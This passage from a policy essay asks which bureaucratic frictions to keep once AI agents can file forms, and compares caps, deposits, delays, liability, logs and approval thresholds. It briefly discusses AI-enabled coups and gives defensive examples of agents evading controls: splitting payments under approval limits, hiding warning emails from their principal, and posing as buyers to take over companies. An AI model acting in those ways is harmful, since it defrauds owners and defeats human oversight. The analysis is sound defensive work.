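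Easier access doesn't always change the nature of an activity. Schmitz and colleagues also cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which raised the number of reports by 33%. This gave the city more work, but presumably most of the reports were about things that needed fixing. Federal courts in the United States have kept working even though the number of self-represented cases has nearly doubled. Mowshowitz would answer that people adjust slowly at first and then quickly, so a few calm years prove little. He may be right, but this makes his prediction hard to test, and an institution would need evidence about its own service before relying on that prediction.

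His advice on replacements is more practical. Where some friction is necessary, he prefers charges to wasted time, because a payment at least goes to someone else, while an hour on hold benefits nobody.

### The power of officials to refuse

Friction also restrains the government. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, University of Virginia law professor Michael Livermore argued that liberal democracies depend on officials who question their superiors, demand reasons and delay orders they oppose. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, and "algoarchy" for government in which algorithms have eliminated people's opportunities to resist. A minister who wants to stop paying benefits to an unpopular group needs thousands of human caseworkers to go along with it, but if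 the system is fully automated, one change to the program may be enough.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to the seizure of power. Coups have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would need far fewer of them. A 2026 forum post, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, adds that models with strong hacking skills reduce the number of people needed for targeted political disruption. No coup of this kind has tested these arguments, but the harm would be so large and so hard to reverse that even a modest probability justifies keeping humans in some positions.

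Requiring a human signature does not ensure that the signer can refuse. Livermore writes that isolated workers clicking "approve" would preserve "only formal human control". Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, notes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) explains that officials matter because we expect people to take responsibility for what they do. To be a real check, officials need time to read a case, colleagues to discuss it with, and some protection if they say no.

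Officials can also abuse the power to refuse, by obstructing a lawful reform or giving contracts to relatives. Albania has announced that, to reduce corruption, an AI system will choose the suppliers for government contracts worth more than $1 billion a year. Livermore accepts that this may be defensible but worries that it would also stop officials from responding to local communities.

Livermore's argument supports keeping officials who can resist an order, but it gives no reason to make a claimant fill in a longer form, because her paperwork doesn't help anyone resist a minister. Someone could accept his argument about caseworkers and still want to abolish most of the forms they handle.

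### The case against accidental safeguards

Researchers who study administrative burden object to treating the public's difficulties with government procedures as a form of protection. The take-up studies found that confusing rules and demands for documents tend to exclude people who are already worse off. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, Donald Moynihan recalls that he couldn't work out his own American immigration forms, despite his doctorate in public administration. He and Pamela Herd, his wife and co-author, also found it overwhelming to get public help for their disabled child. Someone who is ill and left school at 16 is likely to find these tasks even harder.

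Friction is also an unreliable safeguard when nobody designed it as one. Nobody had decided how many lawsuits the difficulty of legal writing should deter, or checked whether it deterred the weak ones. When chatbots removed that difficulty, the courts had nothing ready to replace it.

Agents also make accidental friction less fair. A company with an agent can complete a 20-page form with almost no effort, while someone without one may need a whole day. The form used to hold both of them back, but now it mainly deters the person without an agent. An institution that keeps the form to control its workload will therefore do little to limit a company that uses an agent to file 500 claims.

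Mowshowitz and the burden researchers both want institutions to choose their frictions deliberately. They leave open whether an institution should remove an obstacle that happens to work as a safeguard before it has a replacement. That should depend on whether the harm from a wrong request can be undone. It makes sense to remove the obstacle and watch the results if an official can correct the mistake next month, but the replacement should come first if the damage would be permanent.

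### Six substitutes and whom they restrain

| Substitute | Agent acting for a person | Agents acting for an organisation | Agent with no principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | Restrains it | Restrains them if related companies share the limit | Shuts it out if the limit requires a verified identity |
| Refundable deposit | Restrains it, especially if the person is poor | Restrains them when many claims are weak | Restrains it only if it is short of money |
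| Delay before an irreversible act | Gives the person time to cancel | Gives colleagues time to object | Gives the real owner time to expose an impostor |
| Named liability | Restrains it through the person | Restrains them if someone has assets or a career to lose | Has no effect |
| Log of delegated authority | Shows what the person allowed | Shows who set up the agent | Shuts it out if the institution requires a valid delegation |
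| Human approval above a threshold | Restrains large requests | Restrains them if small requests count towards the total | Restrains it if the approver checks who is behind it |

**Limits per person** have the most evidence, and it is mixed. Only 1.3% of NIH's applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). The annual cap of six therefore stops extreme cases without affecting most researchers, but it hasn't kept the total down. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* reports that by September 2026 the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review for one round, and expected the final number to be well above the record of 33,640 from earlier in the year. NIH doesn't say whether AI caused the increase. The cap couldn't prevent it, because 1,000 researchers who each submit two applications could triple their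 output without breaking the rule.

Applicants can also get around a limit by changing whose name is on the application. NIH's cap covers only project leaders, and researchers may appear in other roles on any number of applications, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). When NIH consulted on a separate cap on how many grants a person may hold at once, some supporters worried that teams would reassign the leading role, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). Companies could do the same with subsidiaries, which agents make easier to set up. A recent American law requires a yearly limit on certain research applications from small businesses and guards against this by counting a company's affiliates toward its limit, as UIC's *NIH Updates* (2026) explains.

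**Refundable deposits** have only reasoning behind them so far. If an institution returns a deposit D to successful applicants and keeps it from the rest, the earlier rule for when an application is worthwhile becomes:

apply if p > (c + D) / (B + D)

If a benefit is worth $300, applying involves $5 of hassle, and a $50 deposit is refunded to successful applicants, people will apply when their chance of success is above about 16%. With an ordinary $50 fee, the threshold is 18%. The deposit therefore deters nearly as many weak claims as the fee, without charging successful applicants. A firm that filed 500 claims, each with a 10% chance of success, would on average win $15,000 but lose $22,500 in deposits, so it would have to choose its cases more carefully.

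Like a fee, a deposit shuts out people who can't spare the money. Many jurisdictions also forbid fees for welfare applications, as Schmitz and colleagues note, and a deposit might break the same rules. Exempting each person's first few claims and charging only frequent filers would be fairer. The Netherlands targeted businesses another way, by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. This removed their reason to file without making it harder for owners to object.

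**Delays** work if the institution also tells someone who can object. A delay alone doesn't restrain an agent, because it can wait as long as necessary. If a company's owner has a 10% chance each day of noticing a false filing, a week's delay gives her a 52% chance of stopping it, and two weeks gives her 77%. The notice has to go somewhere the agent doesn't control, because an agent that manages her inbox could file the warning where she won't see it. This argument is also based on how fraud works rather than on a trial, and delays make honest applicants wait too.

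**Named liability and logs** work best together. A log of delegated authority makes it harder for a principal to deny having given an instruction, though it doesn't prevent mistakes. Liability then gives her a reason to set narrow limits on what her agent can do. Liability is much weaker against an LLC with no assets, unless a court can also hold the people who run it liable. NIH can already withhold future awards from researchers who break its AI rules, which is evidence that institutions can impose liability but not that liability changes how people use their agents. Working designs for logs exist, but there are no comparable results from a public service.

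**Human approval above a threshold** is already common in company banking, where it restrains employees as well as software. The threshold should apply to the day's total, because an agent can get around a per-payment limit by splitting its requests. If only single payments over $10,000 need approval, 20 payments of $9,000 move $180,000 without any. The threshold should also be high enough to give approvers time to think. An official who has to review 200 requests in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, but with 20 requests she has 21 minutes. Requiring fewer approvals may therefore provide a better check, as long as the small requests that go through automatically are easy to reverse.

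### The same appointment in two offices

Suppose a benefits office and a company registry both require a 20-minute appointment with an official. A claimant wants a $300 monthly benefit, and a buyer wants the registry to record that she now controls a company. AI agents can prepare both files, and both offices can check identity remotely.

The benefits office gains little from the appointment. The remote check confirms the claimant's identity, tax records show her income, and a limit of one claim per person limits the number of claims better than making people travel does. A caseworker can still decide the claim and phone her if something looks odd. If the office pays the wrong person, it can stop the payments and try to recover the money.

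At the registry, the current owner has the most to lose and may know nothing about the request. An impostor could use the new record to persuade a bank to change who can sign for the company's account, and then empty the account. By the time a court corrected the register, the money might be gone. An official who meets the current owner can ask whether she meant to sell and whether anyone is pressuring her.

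The figures below are assumptions, and each office should replace them with its own. They cover only the false requests that the appointment would stop but the remote checks would miss.

| For every 1,000 requests | Benefit claim | Change of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Additional false requests stopped | 10 | 3 |
| Loss from each that nobody recovers | $900 | $100,000 |
| Total loss prevented | $9,000 | $300,000 |
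| Cost of the appointments to both sides | $40,000 | $100,000 |

On these assumptions, the benefits office should drop the appointment and the registry should keep it. The case for dropping it gets stronger if the trip deters eligible people. If 50 of them are put off, together they lose $15,000 a month. A buyer who has just paid for a company is much less likely to give up over a 20-minute meeting.

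Either decision could change. The appointment would be worth its cost to the benefits office if each false claim it stopped would otherwise have cost the office more than $4,000, as might happen with a large lump sum. The registry could notify the current owner independently and wait two weeks. If that caught two of the three false requests, the appointment would prevent only $100,000 of losses, about what it costs. The registry could then drop the appointment when the current owner confirms the sale through her own verified account, and keep it when she doesn't reply.

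A disability benefit may need a different kind of appointment, a medical examination to test whether the claimant is ill. An uploaded medical certificate is now weaker evidence of illness. In Brazil, some people have tried to claim temporary disability benefit with AI-generated certificates, and officials have introduced tools to detect them, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Having the claimant's doctor send the certificate directly to the office may still be cheaper than an examination, and easier on a sick person.

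The two decisions also suit the different kinds of principal. Once the benefits office dropped its appointment, a claims company with thousands of clients could file more easily, but still only one claim for each verified person. An agent with no principal isn't entitled to a benefit and would gain much more from taking over a company, which already has a legal identity and perhaps a bank account. The registry should therefore require the current owner to attend, because an agent could pay a stranger to pose as the buyer but would find it much harder to get the owner to come.
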